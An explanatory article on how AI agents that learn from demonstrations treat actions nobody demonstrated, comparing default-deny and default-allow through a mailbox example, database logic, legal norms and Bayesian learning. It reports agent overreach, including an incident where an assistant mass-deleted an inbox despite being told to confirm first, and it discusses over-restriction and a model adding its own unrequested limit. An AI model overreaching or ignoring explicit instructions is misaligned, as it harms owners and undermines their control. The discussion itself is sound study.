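# Default-Deny and Default-Allow Generalization of Permissions from Demonstrations

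## The problem of actions nobody demonstrated

Default-deny and default-allow are rules for actions that nobody has shown or stated to be permitted or forbidden. An agent that follows default-deny treats such actions as forbidden, and one that follows default-allow treats them as permitted. Firewalls and file systems have needed such rules for decades. The choice has become pressing again with AI agents, programs in which a language model operates other software on a person's behalf, because people now often teach these agents a job by demonstrating it.

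A demonstration is a recorded or observed example of someone doing a task acceptably, which an agent is meant to learn from. It conveys things that people find hard to put into words, such as which of three portals the office actually uses. But the agent can take many actions that appear in none of its demonstrations, and it needs some way to decide whether those are permitted.

### How agents learn from demonstrations

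The most literal method is to record a session. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* documents a feature that lets a user perform a workflow once on a Mac while Codex, the company's coding agent, captures the actions and window contents. Codex then drafts a skill, a set of written instructions that lists the steps in order, when to use them, what information the user must supply and how to check the result. Anthropic began to offer something similar in July 2026, according to Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026). Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* says that a recording can run for about ten minutes and that the user can read the proposed skill before saving it. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes an agent that works through the screen as a person does. Its method stays closer to the recording, since the user attaches a saved workflow to a task and the system supplies the recorded steps for the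 agent's current subtask.

A demonstration can also go into the prompt as a worked example. *Syll* (2026) describes an open-source automation tool with a replay method that shows the model the previous, current and next demonstrated steps. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 with and without demonstrations on 85 tasks in Google Slides. On 43 loosely worded tasks, such as making a slide look more professional, the pass rate rose from 76.7% without a demonstration to 90.7% with one whose steps were grouped under named subgoals. On 42 precisely worded tasks, demonstrations brought no benefit. Demonstrations therefore help when instructions are vague, and vague instructions seldom state limits on what the agent may do.

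Agents' earlier runs are another source of examples. Xing and colleagues mention AWM, a 2024 system that derives workflows from these runs and retrieves them for new tasks. Users' approvals can also serve as examples. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and turns each approval a user gives into a rule for later requests.

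Demonstrations contain almost only permitted actions because people filter them at several points. Demonstrators have no reason to perform forbidden actions, and curators then remove what went wrong. *Work2Skill* (2026) assembled 350 recordings of people doing desktop tasks. It left out tasks that no person could complete and discarded recordings that omitted key operations or ended in an incorrect state. A language model then turned each recording into a skill, with instructions to drop retries and idle actions unless they taught something about recovering from errors. OpenAI advises users to stop recording once the workflow is complete instead of "continuing into unrelated cleanup".

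The learner consequently gets no examples labeled "never do this". In one *Work2Skill* task, a user asks for help with an unfinished tax return and tells the agent not to submit it yet. A recording of somebody doing this correctly ends at the review screen, but it would look the same if the person had intended to submit the return and stopped early. The prohibition appears only in the instruction. To fill such gaps in words, Anthropic suggests that users narrate, for instance to explain "why you skip a step", and OpenAI suggests that they add hidden preferences to the skill afterwards.

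Even an action that appears in a recording may not be permitted in the next task. Under the *Work2Skill* policy, a recorded change shows how the interface works but "does not authorize an extra persistent mutation", meaning a lasting change the task did not call for. The authority has to come from the task instruction. In a restaurant-booking skill that a model wrote under this policy, the agent must not accept a different time slot unless the task authorises alternatives. The user's request contained no such rule, so the model had in effect added its own small default-deny clause.

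### A shared mailbox

Suppose an assistant for an office's shared mailbox can take ten kinds of action: read a message, label it, archive it, reply to someone inside the company, write a draft, set a reminder, reply to someone outside, forward a message outside, delete a message, and change who has access to the mailbox. Its owner has given it a record of twelve actions, all of which fall under the first four kinds.

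The other six kinds are undemonstrated actions, which the agent could take but which appear in none of its demonstrations. This division is realistic. Google, for example, sets separate permissions for applications that connect to Gmail. Only the broadest lets an application permanently delete mail without sending it to the trash first, and a separate permission for administrators governs who can manage the mail.

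Suppose the owner would accept drafts and reminders but none of the other four. The permitted set, meaning all the actions the owner would accept, demonstrated or not, then has six members, four of which the assistant has seen. The assistant can err by overreach, which is taking an action outside the permitted set, or by over-restriction, which is withholding an action inside it. If the work calls for each of the six at some point, the two defaults give these results.

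| Undemonstrated action | Would the owner accept it? | Default-deny | Default-allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a draft | Yes | Over-restriction | Correct |
| Set a reminder | Yes | Over-restriction | Correct |
| Reply outside | No | Correct | Overreach |
| Forward outside | No | Correct | Overreach |
| Delete | No | Correct | Overreach |
| Change access settings | No | Correct | Overreach |

Default-deny gets two of the six actions wrong and default-allow gets four wrong. With the actions divided this way, default-deny can err only by over-restriction and default-allow only by overreach. These counts are weak evidence about which rule is better, because they depend on what the owner would accept. If the owner would accept everything except changes to the access settings, default-deny would make five mistakes and default-allow one. The mistakes also differ in severity. A missing reminder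 is a nuisance, but sending a confidential message to a stranger may be much worse.

A default determines whether an assistant treats an undemonstrated action as permitted, but it doesn't give the assistant a reason to take that action. A default-allow assistant deletes mail when deletion looks like a sensible step, for example when the mailbox is full and someone has asked it to sort things out. Overreach can therefore stay hidden through weeks of ordinary work until an unusual situation arises.

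Researchers draw the boundary of overreach in slightly different places. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, study agents that do more than a harmless request called for. They start from the observation that users rarely list what is off-limits, so that the agent has to infer its scope. They call an action overeager if it meets two conditions:

- the prompt authorises it neither explicitly nor implicitly;
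- it changes something, or reads from a listed set of sensitive places, such as the folder that holds login keys.

Overreach as defined here is broader because it has no second condition. If the mailbox owner wanted one folder left unread, opening a dull message in it would be overreach.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measures overreach against the user's request, and its simulated agent starts actions that go beyond what the user asked for. An action can go beyond the request and still be permitted. If the owner asks the assistant to label today's invoices and it also archives them, it has done more than it was asked to do, but the owner would accept the archiving on most days. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, recommends that permission systems separate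 what an agent may do from what the user asked for. The practitioners also cared whether they could undo an action and find out afterwards what had happened.

### What to believe and what to do

Discussions of defaults often confuse how likely the agent should think it is that the owner would accept an undemonstrated action with what the agent should do while it is unsure.

The answers can differ. The assistant might be 90% confident that the owner would accept the deletion of an apparent duplicate message and still do well to leave it alone, because if it is wrong, it may destroy the only copy. It might think the owner is no more likely than not to want reminders and still reasonably set one, since the owner can remove it in a second. Beliefs depend on evidence, while choices also depend on how much harm each mistake would do.

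Default-deny can be a rule about belief or a rule about choice. If the record contains no drafts, an assistant following the first rule concludes that the owner forbids them. An assistant following the second writes no drafts for now but draws no conclusion about the owner's wishes. The two behave alike until new information arrives. Suppose the owner mentions to a colleague, in a message the assistant reads, that a prepared draft would have saved an hour. The first assistant may explain the remark away because it contradicts its belief, while the second can take it as evidence on an open question. Default-allow divides in the same way. An assistant may send outside replies because it believes the owner approves, or it may send them without knowing whether the owner approves.

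Separating the two questions allows a third response, which is for the assistant to ask. Asking is an action rather than a belief, and an agent does it because its belief is unsettled. In Li and colleagues' formal model, every request that an agent makes to a tool receives one of three decisions: allow, deny or ask. The system must never silently allow a request that the current policy does not cover, so anything ambiguous ends in a refusal or a question. It must also keep questions rare, because people who see many prompts start to click "Allow" without reading.

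In the mailbox, asking six questions would prevent all the mistakes in the table, but it would interrupt the user six times. An agent can also ask about some parts of a job and do the rest without asking. In a test case from Qu and colleagues, a user casually asks for a tidy-up of a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup that holds the only copy of some production passwords. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the other three. Whether an answer is worth the bother of giving it depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

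Some failures have nothing to do with defaults. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that an assistant began to mass-delete the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, even though she had told it to "confirm before acting". The assistant broke an explicit rule, so a different default for actions nobody demonstrated would not have helped her.

### What counts as the same action

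Someone had to choose the table's division into ten kinds of action. Suppose a new colleague, Dana, joins the legal department and writes to the shared mailbox. No demonstration contains a reply to Dana, so if "the same action" means the same words to the same person, replying to her is an undemonstrated action. So is reading any message that arrived after the recording ended. An assistant that applied default-deny this literally could only repeat twelve past events, and it could not repeat the archiving, since those messages are already in the archive.

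Any useful default-deny agent requires new actions to match its demonstrations in some details and ignores the rest. It treats the details it ignores as a default-allow agent would, accepting new names, dates and wordings because nobody prohibited them.

Choosing the features is hard because one recording fits many descriptions. Suppose one of the twelve actions was a reply to Sam in accounts, who had asked about an invoice. The owner may have been showing the assistant how to answer Sam, anyone in accounts, anyone with a company address, or anyone who writes in. All four readings fit the recording. Under the first two, the assistant isn't allowed to answer Dana. Under the last, it is also allowed to answer a customer, which the owner would not accept.

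Designers of systems that learn from examples faced this problem long before language models. In 2001, St. Amant, Zettlemoyer and colleagues discussed it in *Visual Generalization in Programming by Example* as the "data description problem", a term from Daniel Halbert's earlier work. When a user clicks on a file called foo.bar during a demonstration, the user may mean that particular file, any file with that name, or whatever icon is at that position on the screen. Each interpretation produces a different program.

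Today a language model usually makes the choice. The *Work2Skill* policy has the model replace names, dates and file names with parameters when they are inputs to the task, and keep selection rules, quantities and scope. In the mailbox example, "Sam" would become "the sender". Whether "inside the company" survives depends on whether the model classifies it as a rule or as a coincidence of the recorded week. The policy warns against turning one observed value into a universal requirement, which favors the wider reading. Where the evidence is incomplete, it requires a check that the agent can make on screen, or a stated limitation. An instruction to reply if the sender has a company address, and otherwise to stop, would meet that requirement.

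The same recording can be divided into larger or smaller pieces. Xing and colleagues present seven recorded actions for formatting a slide title either as seven separate steps or as three subgoals, and one version marks the font size of 36 as a value that may change. Such marks did not measurably raise the pass rate in their experiment, but they would matter for a permission check, because the demonstration sets no limit on a value that may change.

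Approvals raise the same question as recordings. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to email a financial report with a tool for sending attachments. A user who clicks "Always Allow" has one report and one recipient in mind, but the permission attaches to the tool, so it covers every later attachment to any address. ConLeash describes each request more precisely, by the data's source, destination and sensitivity, and by the action's effect. It allows a later request only if it falls within limits the user has already approved. Security engineers were turning exact records into general rules for ordinary programs long before they had to secure agents.

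The choice of description can change the kind of mistake a default makes. One of Google's Gmail permissions covers both managing drafts and sending mail, and none of them distinguishes recipients inside a company from those outside. Suppose the mailbox system files Sam's reply under that permission. Drafts, outside replies and outside forwards now all count as demonstrated. A strict default-deny assistant will write drafts, as the owner would like, and will still withhold reminders. It will also treat answering customers and forwarding mail to strangers as permitted. With the same owner, recording and rule, the assistant now makes one over-restriction and two overreaches instead of two over-restrictions.

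## The closed-world assumption and rules for what is left unsaid

Once someone has chosen how to describe the recorded actions, the mailbox assistant has a list of them and must decide how to treat actions that are not on it. Database researchers faced the same question in the 1970s, because most databases list only what is true. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gives the example of an airline database that contains every flight and the cities it connects. Someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse will conclude that the flight does not connect the two cities.

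That conclusion rests on the closed-world assumption, the rule that whatever a list does not contain or imply is false. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown.

### Missing entries in a database

Reiter illustrates the difference with four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. Teacher a teaches A and B, teacher b teaches B, and teacher c teaches C. The table has no entry for d. If someone asks who does not teach B, the natural answer is c and d. Ordinary logic gives no names, because nothing in the table rules out c or d teaching B. Without the closed-world assumption, getting the natural answer would require listing the eight pairs that do not hold as well as the four that do. In most databases the negative facts would far outnumber the positive ones, so designers leave them out.

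Reiter stresses that leaving out negative facts "presumes total knowledge" of the subject. If the person who compiled the table did not know whether a teaches C, the blank would still mean that a does not.

Databases can also contain rules. In Reiter's inventory example, every supplier of a part also supplies its subparts, so the database implies facts that nobody entered. His general definition therefore treats a fact as false only if it does not follow from the entries and rules together. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes how a program can apply this idea by searching for a proof of a statement and inferring that the statement is false if every possible proof fails. Clark showed that all such negative conclusions follow from a "completed" database, which treats the conditions given for a fact as the only conditions under which it holds. For example, "badge holders may enter"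 becomes "badge holders, and nobody else, may enter". Similarly, a default-deny permission checker searches for an entry that allows a request and refuses if it finds none.

Conclusions of this kind are provisional. In ordinary logic, a new fact never overturns an old conclusion, because whatever followed from the old facts still follows from the larger set. Poole and Mackworth (2016), in *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, point out that this no longer holds once one assumes a database is complete. Suppose Ana's name is missing from a course's enrolment list. A reader who takes the list as complete concludes that she isn't enrolled, and must withdraw that conclusion when the registrar adds her. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic.

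The assumption can also produce a contradiction. If a database contains only the statement "A or B is true", neither A nor B follows from it, so the closed-world assumption makes both false, which contradicts the statement. An open-world reader just doesn't know which of the two is true. Reiter showed that this contradiction cannot arise in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which are statements that assert at most one positive fact each. "Sam works in accounts" and "if Sam works in accounts, Sam is a colleague" are Horn clauses, but "A or B" is not. Later logicians weakened the assumption so that it leaves A and B undecided while still making unrelated facts false.

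People do pass on either-or information. A deputy might tell the mailbox assistant that the owner has agreed to let it empty one of two folders, but not remember which. If default-deny is a rule about what to believe, the assistant must conclude that the owner forbids emptying either folder, which contradicts what the deputy said. If it is a rule about what to do, the assistant leaves both folders alone for now without contradicting the deputy.

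The recorded reply to Sam raises a similar difficulty because it fits several permissions, from answering Sam alone to answering anyone who writes in. The assistant can be sure that at least one of these holds without being able to derive any particular one. If it then treated every permission it could not derive as denied, it would deny them all, including whichever one made the recorded reply acceptable. Someone therefore has to choose a description of what the reply shows to be permitted before a default can be applied.

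### Two lists of rules

A closed-world assumption about norms can apply to either the list of permissions or the list of prohibitions. Default-deny closes the list of permissions, so an action is forbidden unless a permission for it follows from what the assistant knows. Default-allow closes the list of prohibitions, so an action is permitted unless a prohibition on it does. The two rules give opposite results for every action that neither list covers. Imielinski (1999), reviewing Reiter's paper, called the closed-world and open-world readings of a database equally reasonable, and there is likewise no purely logical reason to close one list rather than the other.

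Suppose the mailbox owner, besides supplying the record of twelve actions, has told the assistant never to change the access settings.

| Action | What the owner has conveyed | Neither list closed | Default-deny | Default-allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | A demonstration | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Change access settings | A prohibition | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Delete | Nothing | Unknown | Forbidden | Permitted |

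Under default-deny, the owner's prohibition changes none of the answers, since the assistant would have treated the access settings as off-limits anyway. Reiter states the general result that removing every purely negative statement from a consistent Horn database changes no closed-world answer. A stated prohibition is still useful because it distinguishes an action the owner has refused from one that nobody has considered, and it would remain in force if somebody later switched the assistant to default-allow. It also exposes a conflict if the owner grants a loosely worded permission, such as permission to do whatever clears the backlog.

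A default-deny assistant becomes freer as the owner adds permissions, while a default-allow assistant becomes more restricted as the owner adds prohibitions. So if the owner forgets an entry, the default-deny assistant will be too restricted and the default-allow assistant will overreach.

An agent that has learned only from demonstrations has some permissions and no prohibitions. Default-allow permits anything not prohibited, so it would permit everything. Default-deny at least has some permissions to work from, but it prohibits everything else, which assumes that the list of permissions is complete. That assumption suits an airline's flight schedule, because the airline wants passengers to find all its flights. Nothing in a demonstration shows that the list is complete, because a person recording a workflow stops when the work is finished, not when they have shown every permitted action.

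If the mailbox record contains every action from the recorded session, the assistant can conclude that nobody deleted a message during that session. To conclude that the owner forbids deletion, the assistant needs a further premise, for example that the owner set out to demonstrate everything it is allowed to do.

### Granted permission and mere silence

In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright calls an action weakly permitted if it is not forbidden. It is strongly permitted if the authority has also subjected it to a norm, which roughly means that the authority has considered the action and decided to allow it. Strong permission also covers whatever follows logically from the authority's other norms, even if the authority never thought of it.

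Von Wright needs the distinction between strong and weak permission because nobody can list all possible actions in advance. New kinds of action appear as skills and institutions change, and a lawgiver has no reason to consider tobacco before people have it. The mailbox owner has the same problem with software. If an update adds a button that publishes a whole conversation as a web link, the owner's demonstrations and prohibitions will not cover it. A default-allow assistant may use the button immediately, but it has only weak permission to do so. It has something close to strong permission to archive, because the owner handed over the record as an example of acceptable work.

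Governatori and Mullins (2019), in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, derive weak permission in the way that Clark's program derives a negative fact. An action is weakly permitted when the attempt to derive an obligation to do the opposite fails. They also show why a rule may need to distinguish weak permission from strong, using three imaginary sections of Italian tax law:

- Anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a year must pay Italian tax on their worldwide income.
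- Citizens of a country that has a tax treaty with Italy are exempt if they keep their fiscal residence there.
- Anyone who is exempt for some other reason, and chooses not to pay in Italy, must declare where they do pay.

A treaty citizen has an express exemption, which is a strong permission not to pay. Someone who stayed for only 100 days has a weak permission, because the obligation never applied to them, and must make the declaration. Similarly, the mailbox owner could let the assistant act without comment on anything the owner has granted, but require it to report anything it did only because no rule forbade it.

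Some legal theorists have held that silence in the law always amounts to permission. Hans Kelsen argued that a legal order cannot have gaps, since it leaves people free to do whatever it does not prohibit. Joseph Raz similarly held that where the law is silent, everything not prohibited is permitted as a matter of meaning, so a judge should reject a claim to a service that no law grants.

Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, replies that a rule that is true by definition cannot settle a case. If "permitted" means only "not forbidden", then calling an action permitted means only that nobody has forbidden it, and does not protect the person who does it. If judges have a duty to protect people in unregulated situations, that duty must come from a source of law. Von Wright similarly holds that a rule permitting everything not forbidden is itself a norm,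 which an authority may or may not have issued. He calls a system of norms closed if it contains such a rule and covers every action, and open if it leaves gaps.

This seems right for assistants too. Either the owner or the developer has to choose the default. If an assistant deletes a message and accurately explains that no rule prevented it, the explanation does not show whether the owner would accept the deletion.

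The opposite rule, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, can be impossible to follow if taken literally. Suppose no norm permits the assistant to delete a message, and none permits it to leave the message where it is. The rule forbids both, so the assistant breaks it whatever it does. Von Wright observes that the literal rule could work only if the authority had already permitted, for every possible act, either doing it or not doing it, which would require the complete inventory he thinks impossible. One remedy he suggests is to apply the rule only to doing things, so that not doing them is always permitted.

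A default-deny agent cannot forbid both an action and its omission, because it must do one or the other. Any workable version therefore applies the rule only to actions and allows inaction by default. Suppose the owner has scheduled a message for five o'clock, and at four a colleague points out a serious error in it. Canceling the message is an undemonstrated action and letting it go out is an omission, so a strict default-deny assistant lets it go out. Default-allow avoids the logical problem because an agent can have permission both to do something and to refrain from it. This makes default-allow simpler to state, though not necessarily better to follow.

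### How institutions choose

A closure principle is a rule that settles the status of every action the known rules do not mention. *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) defines two, following earlier work by the legal scholar John Mikhail. Under the natural liberty principle, any action not explicitly forbidden is permitted. Under the residual prohibition principle, any action not explicitly permitted is forbidden. A child who hears "You can't play in the living room" and applies natural liberty will feel free to play anywhere else in the house, while a child who hears "You can play in the living room" and applies residual prohibition will play only there. Gaus and Nichols (2017) found in *Moral Learning in the Open Society* that people tend to infer natural liberty from prohibitions and residual prohibition from permissions.

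Legal systems use both principles and assign them by role. The English judge Sir John Laws wrote that a citizen may do anything that is not forbidden, while public bodies, above all government, may do only what is allowed. The Czech constitution has a similar pair of rules. A plausible reason for the division is that citizens pursue their own purposes and don't need permission to have them, whereas a public body exists to serve purposes that other people have set.

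The line between the roles isn't always where the maxim would put it. In a 1945 memorandum, the British government lawyer Granville Ram wrote that a corporation created by statute, such as a railway company, has only the powers that statute confers, but that a minister may exercise any power of the Crown that no statute has taken away. The defaults differ although both serve the public. A committee of the House of Lords noted in 2013 that a leading textbook disputes whether the memorandum describes current law. Parliament has also changed a default outright, through the Localism Act 2011. The Act gave local authorities in England a general power of competence after a long period in which they could do only what statutes allowed, though their work stayed largely the same.

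Churches have also argued over closure principles, and one of these closely resembles learning from demonstrations. Under the regulative principle of worship, a service may include only what scripture commands or models, so an example can grant permission as well as an instruction can. The rival normative principle allows whatever scripture does not prohibit, provided it agrees with the peace and unity of the church. The New Testament neither forbids reading out notices during a service nor contains an example of it, so the normative principle permits notices and the regulative principle excludes them.

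Churches that hold the regulative principle commonly distinguish the elements of worship, such as prayer and preaching, from its circumstances, such as the hour of the service, and leave the circumstances to ordinary judgment. A default-deny assistant makes the same kind of distinction when it ignores the names and dates in a demonstration.

### Acting for someone else

By these precedents, a mailbox assistant looks more like a public body than a citizen. The mail belongs to other people, and the assistant has its job only because the owner gave it one. That favors residual prohibition. Taken literally, however, residual prohibition would stop the assistant from drafting a reply it is allowed to send, a restriction that employers don't normally place on human assistants.

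The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, covers unstated permissions through implied authority. Under this law, an agent may do what the principal, the person they act for, has expressly authorized, along with anything necessary or incidental to that task, as the agent reasonably understands the principal's wishes. A shop manager can normally order routine stock without asking each time, but an estate agent hired to find a buyer for a house normally cannot sign the contract of sale for the owner.

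Implied authority keeps the list of permissions closed but adds rules for deriving more permissions from it, much as Reiter's inventory derives the supply of subparts from the supply of parts. In the mailbox, permission to reply inside the company would imply permission to write a draft, and arguably permission to set a reminder to finish a reply. A default-deny assistant using these rules could avoid both of its over-restrictions and would still refrain from the four actions the owner would not accept. The access settings are an especially clear case, because an agent generally may not hand over the principal's business to someone else without consent.

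The word "incidental" is a weak limit, because a determined agent can connect almost anything to its task. If the mailbox is full and new messages are bouncing, deleting old ones is in a sense necessary for answering mail. The legal test limits such reasoning by considering what the principal wants as well as what the task needs. An agent who expects the owner to object to deletion has no implied authority to delete, even if deleting would help. Courts tend to read formal powers of attorney even more narrowly. For example, a general power to manage someone's property does not ordinarily include a power to give it away.

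A software assistant is less able than a shop manager to apply this test. The manager knows which orders are normal in the trade and has usually watched the owner react to earlier decisions. The assistant has twelve recorded actions and whatever its model has learned about offices in general. A human agent who exceeds their authority may also have to compensate the principal, so they have a reason to ask when in doubt. The assistant has no money to lose, so its developer has to build in a reason to ask.

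## What the absence of an action tells a learner

To infer a prohibition from the missing deletions, the mailbox assistant needs an assumption about why its record contains those twelve actions and no others. Probability theory can make this assumption precise, and it shows that the same missing deletions can be strong evidence of a prohibition under one assumption and no evidence under another.

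### Examples drawn from the permitted set

Suppose the assistant thinks the owner may accept only the four kinds of action in the record, those four plus drafts and reminders, or all ten. Its starting belief, or prior, is that these three possibilities are equally likely. It can update this belief with Bayes' theorem by multiplying the prior for each possibility by the likelihood, which is the probability of getting this record if that possibility were true. It then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior.

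If each recorded action is a random draw from a permitted set of k equally likely kinds, any particular kind comes up with probability 1/k. A particular sequence of n actions then has probability (1/k)ⁿ if the set contains all of them, and zero otherwise. Among the sets that contain every example, smaller sets therefore have higher likelihoods, and their advantage multiplies with each new example. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths called this the size principle in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference* (2001).

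| Kinds of action the owner would accept | Likelihood of the twelve recorded actions | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four in the record | (1/4)¹², about 1 in 17 million | 33.3% | 99.2% |
| Those four, drafts and reminders | (1/6)¹², about 1 in 2.2 billion | 33.3% | 0.8% |
| All ten | (1/10)¹², 1 in a trillion | 33.3% | 0.002% |

The evidence favors the narrowest set over the middle one by about 130 to 1 and over the widest by about 60,000 to 1. The first ratio also follows more directly from the missing actions. If the owner accepted drafts and reminders, a third of all draws would produce one or the other, and the chance that twelve draws would miss both is (4/6)¹², or about 1 in 130. Three draws would miss both about 30% of the time, so a record of three actions would be weak evidence that the owner doesn't accept drafts and reminders.

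Three possibilities are too few to describe a real owner, because each of the six undemonstrated kinds of action may be acceptable or not. That makes 64 possible permitted sets. If the assistant gives all 64 the same prior, each undemonstrated kind starts with a 50% chance of being permitted, and the twelve examples lower that to about 8%. The chance that the owner would accept at least one of the six is still more than one in three.

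With the owner described earlier, who would accept drafts and reminders, the assistant in the table is 99% sure of something false. Its arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumption about random draws, which can fail in several ways. For example, some permitted actions are rare. If drafts and reminders together make up 2% of the owner's work, twelve random actions will miss both 78% of the time, and the odds for the narrowest set over the middle one fall from 130:1 to about 1.3:1.

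Recorded actions also come in clusters. Someone who replies to a message has just read it and may archive it right after, so twelve actions may come from only four pieces of work. If those count as four independent draws, the odds are about 5 to 1.

### Examples chosen without regard to the boundary

The size principle does not favor the narrowest set if the examples were chosen without regard to what the owner would accept. Suppose a technician makes twelve random picks from all ten actions, and the owner marks each pick as acceptable or not. By luck, the owner accepts all twelve. The probability of picking that sequence was (1/10)¹² whichever permitted set is the true one. The likelihoods are equal, so each of the three possibilities keeps its prior probability of one third.

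This is called weak sampling, whereas strong sampling draws examples only from the permitted set. *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) applies weak sampling to a toy with many parts, some of which do something. A person who tries parts at random gets strong evidence about those parts and none about the rest. They may still think that working parts are rare, but only if they already thought so.

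The approvals that ConLeash turns into rules are closer to weak sampling than to strong sampling, because the agent picks the request and the user only answers it. If an agent has never asked to set a reminder, the lack of an approval for reminders comes from the agent's own choices, so the agent should not treat it as a sign of what the user wants.

Ordinary work can have the same effect. If the week's mail called only for reading, labeling, archiving and internal replies, the owner would have produced the same record no matter what else they allowed. An assistant usually can't tell whether this happened. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the record consists of random draws from the permitted set and a 50% chance that the mail called for only those four kinds of action. Its belief in the narrowest set then drops from 99% to 50%. After a thousand more actions of the same four kinds,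 the figure would still be 50%, because both explanations fit those actions equally well. The assistant would learn more by asking the owner whether the record was meant to be complete.

Editing can turn weak sampling back into strong sampling. Suppose the technician's random picks include some that the owner rejects, and someone removes those before handing over the record, as curators of demonstrations do. The remaining picks are a random draw from the permitted set, so the size principle applies again even though nobody considered the boundary while recording. Actions that the work never called for are still missing from the record. Editing also discards better evidence, since a rejected deletion kept in the record and labeled as rejected would directly settle whether deletions are permitted.

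### Guessing the smallest set

Research on language learning arrived at a preference for small sets without using probabilities. Children hear sentences that belong to their language, but adults seldom tell them which sentences do not. An agent that learns from demonstrations is in much the same position. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed which families of languages a learner can identify from acceptable sentences alone. The linguist Robert Berwick later drew on this work for the subset principle. Under this principle, if two candidate languages both fit everything the learner has heard and one contains the other, the learner should guess the smaller one.

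One precise form of default-deny is to always guess the smallest permitted set that contains every demonstrated action. If the guess is too small, a later demonstration can correct it by showing an action outside the set, such as the owner recording a draft. Acceptable examples can't correct a guess that is too large, because every action the owner demonstrates already lies inside it. An assistant that starts by assuming it may do all ten things would therefore discover a mistake only by overreaching and receiving a complaint.

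The subset principle therefore favors over-restriction because later examples can correct it, not because it is the less likely mistake. A subset learner is also as strict after one archived message as after a thousand, whereas a learner that follows the size principle becomes strict gradually.

Angluin also found the condition for this kind of learning to succeed. Each candidate set must have a finite group of examples, which she called a tell-tale, that no smaller candidate inside that set fully contains. Ten kinds of action meet the condition because each possible set is finite and can be its own tell-tale. The condition fails for outside correspondents if the candidates are every finite list of addresses plus "anyone at all". Any finite set of examples fits some finite list, so a subset learner will keep adding addresses one at a time and never conclude that it may answer anyone at all.

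The principle also doesn't settle the choice when neither candidate is a subset of the other. Sam works in accounts and asked about an invoice, so the recorded reply fits both "answer anyone in accounts" and "answer anyone who asks about an invoice". The assistant could limit its answers to people who meet both descriptions, but only if it counts that combination as a candidate.

### Examples chosen to teach

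People who record a workflow for an assistant choose their examples on purpose, so neither random draws nor a technician's blind tests describe how those examples are chosen. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths modeled this kind of choice in *A Rational Account of Pedagogical Reasoning* (2014). In their model, the teacher prefers examples that would lead the learner to the right conclusion, and the learner interprets them assuming the teacher chose them for that reason. The probability that a teacher who wants to convey h will choose the examples d is proportional to P(h | d)^α, where P(h | d) is the learner's belief in h after seeing d, and α measures how consistently the teacher picks the best examples. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random.

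*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with the concept "even number". If examples are drawn at random from a finite list of even numbers, 2, 2, 2 is as likely as 2, 18, 202. A helpful teacher would choose 2, 18, 202, because a learner who saw 2 three times would probably think the concept was just the number 2.

In the mailbox version of the model, the owner chooses from three ready-made records, which show four, six and ten kinds of action. An owner who accepts only four kinds can hand over only the four-kind record. An owner who accepts six can hand over the four-kind or the six-kind record, and an owner who accepts everything can hand over any of the three. A learner who receives the four-kind record and draws no conclusion from the missing actions gives each of the three permitted sets a probability of one third.

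- **The owner anticipates this learner.** With α set to 1, an owner who accepts six kinds picks the four-kind record 40% of the time, and one who accepts all ten picks it 18% of the time.
- **The learner anticipates the owner.** On receiving the four-kind record, the learner now believes in the narrowest set with a probability of 63%.
- **Both repeat the reasoning.** After one more round the figure is 74%.

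If the owner always picks the most informative record, the four-kind record proves that the owner accepts only those four kinds. The learner reaches default-deny without any random sampling, by reasoning only that an owner who accepted drafts would have shown one.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people who demonstrate in order to teach do this. They had 60 people move through a grid of colored tiles, after telling them which colors were safe and which would lose them points. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a partner would watch their route and then cross a different grid, and that the partner's points would count toward their own bonus. Participants who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those who were teaching detoured over several safe colors and went back and forth between them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, against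 0.10 for the others.

A learner has some reason to be wary of a color that one of the teachers never touched, but much less reason if the person was only crossing the grid, because an efficient route leaves out many harmless tiles. Ho and colleagues also gave the routes to a standard algorithm that estimates what a demonstrator values from their behavior. Its estimates were more accurate when the routes came from people who were teaching, although the algorithm does not account for teaching.

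What a learner can infer from a missing action depends on what the teacher is trying to teach. In the grid experiment, people were trying to show which tiles were safe. Someone who records how to clear the morning's mail is usually trying to show a sequence of steps, so the recording shows how to do the task but gives almost no information about the limits of what is permitted.

### How people interpret stated rules

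Gaus and Nichols had used the teaching model to predict that people would infer residual prohibition from permissions and natural liberty from prohibitions, since a helpful teacher would list every permission in the first case and every prohibition in the second. Some participants reported reasoning this way, including one who wrote that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that".

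Stegall and colleagues provide the clearest numbers. They gave 80 adults a story about a farm with red, blue, yellow and green barns, where the mice follow a rule book. Half read that mice are allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and the other half read that mice must not visit those two. Everybody then rated from 1 to 6 how permissible it would be for a mouse called Marky to visit the green barn. The average rating was 1.93 after the permissions and 5.74 after the prohibitions.

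The story made the inference easy, however. Participants read that the rule book "has only two rules", so they knew the list was complete, which the mailbox assistant does not know. The barns also differed only in color, so participants had no other reason to allow or forbid a visit to the green one.
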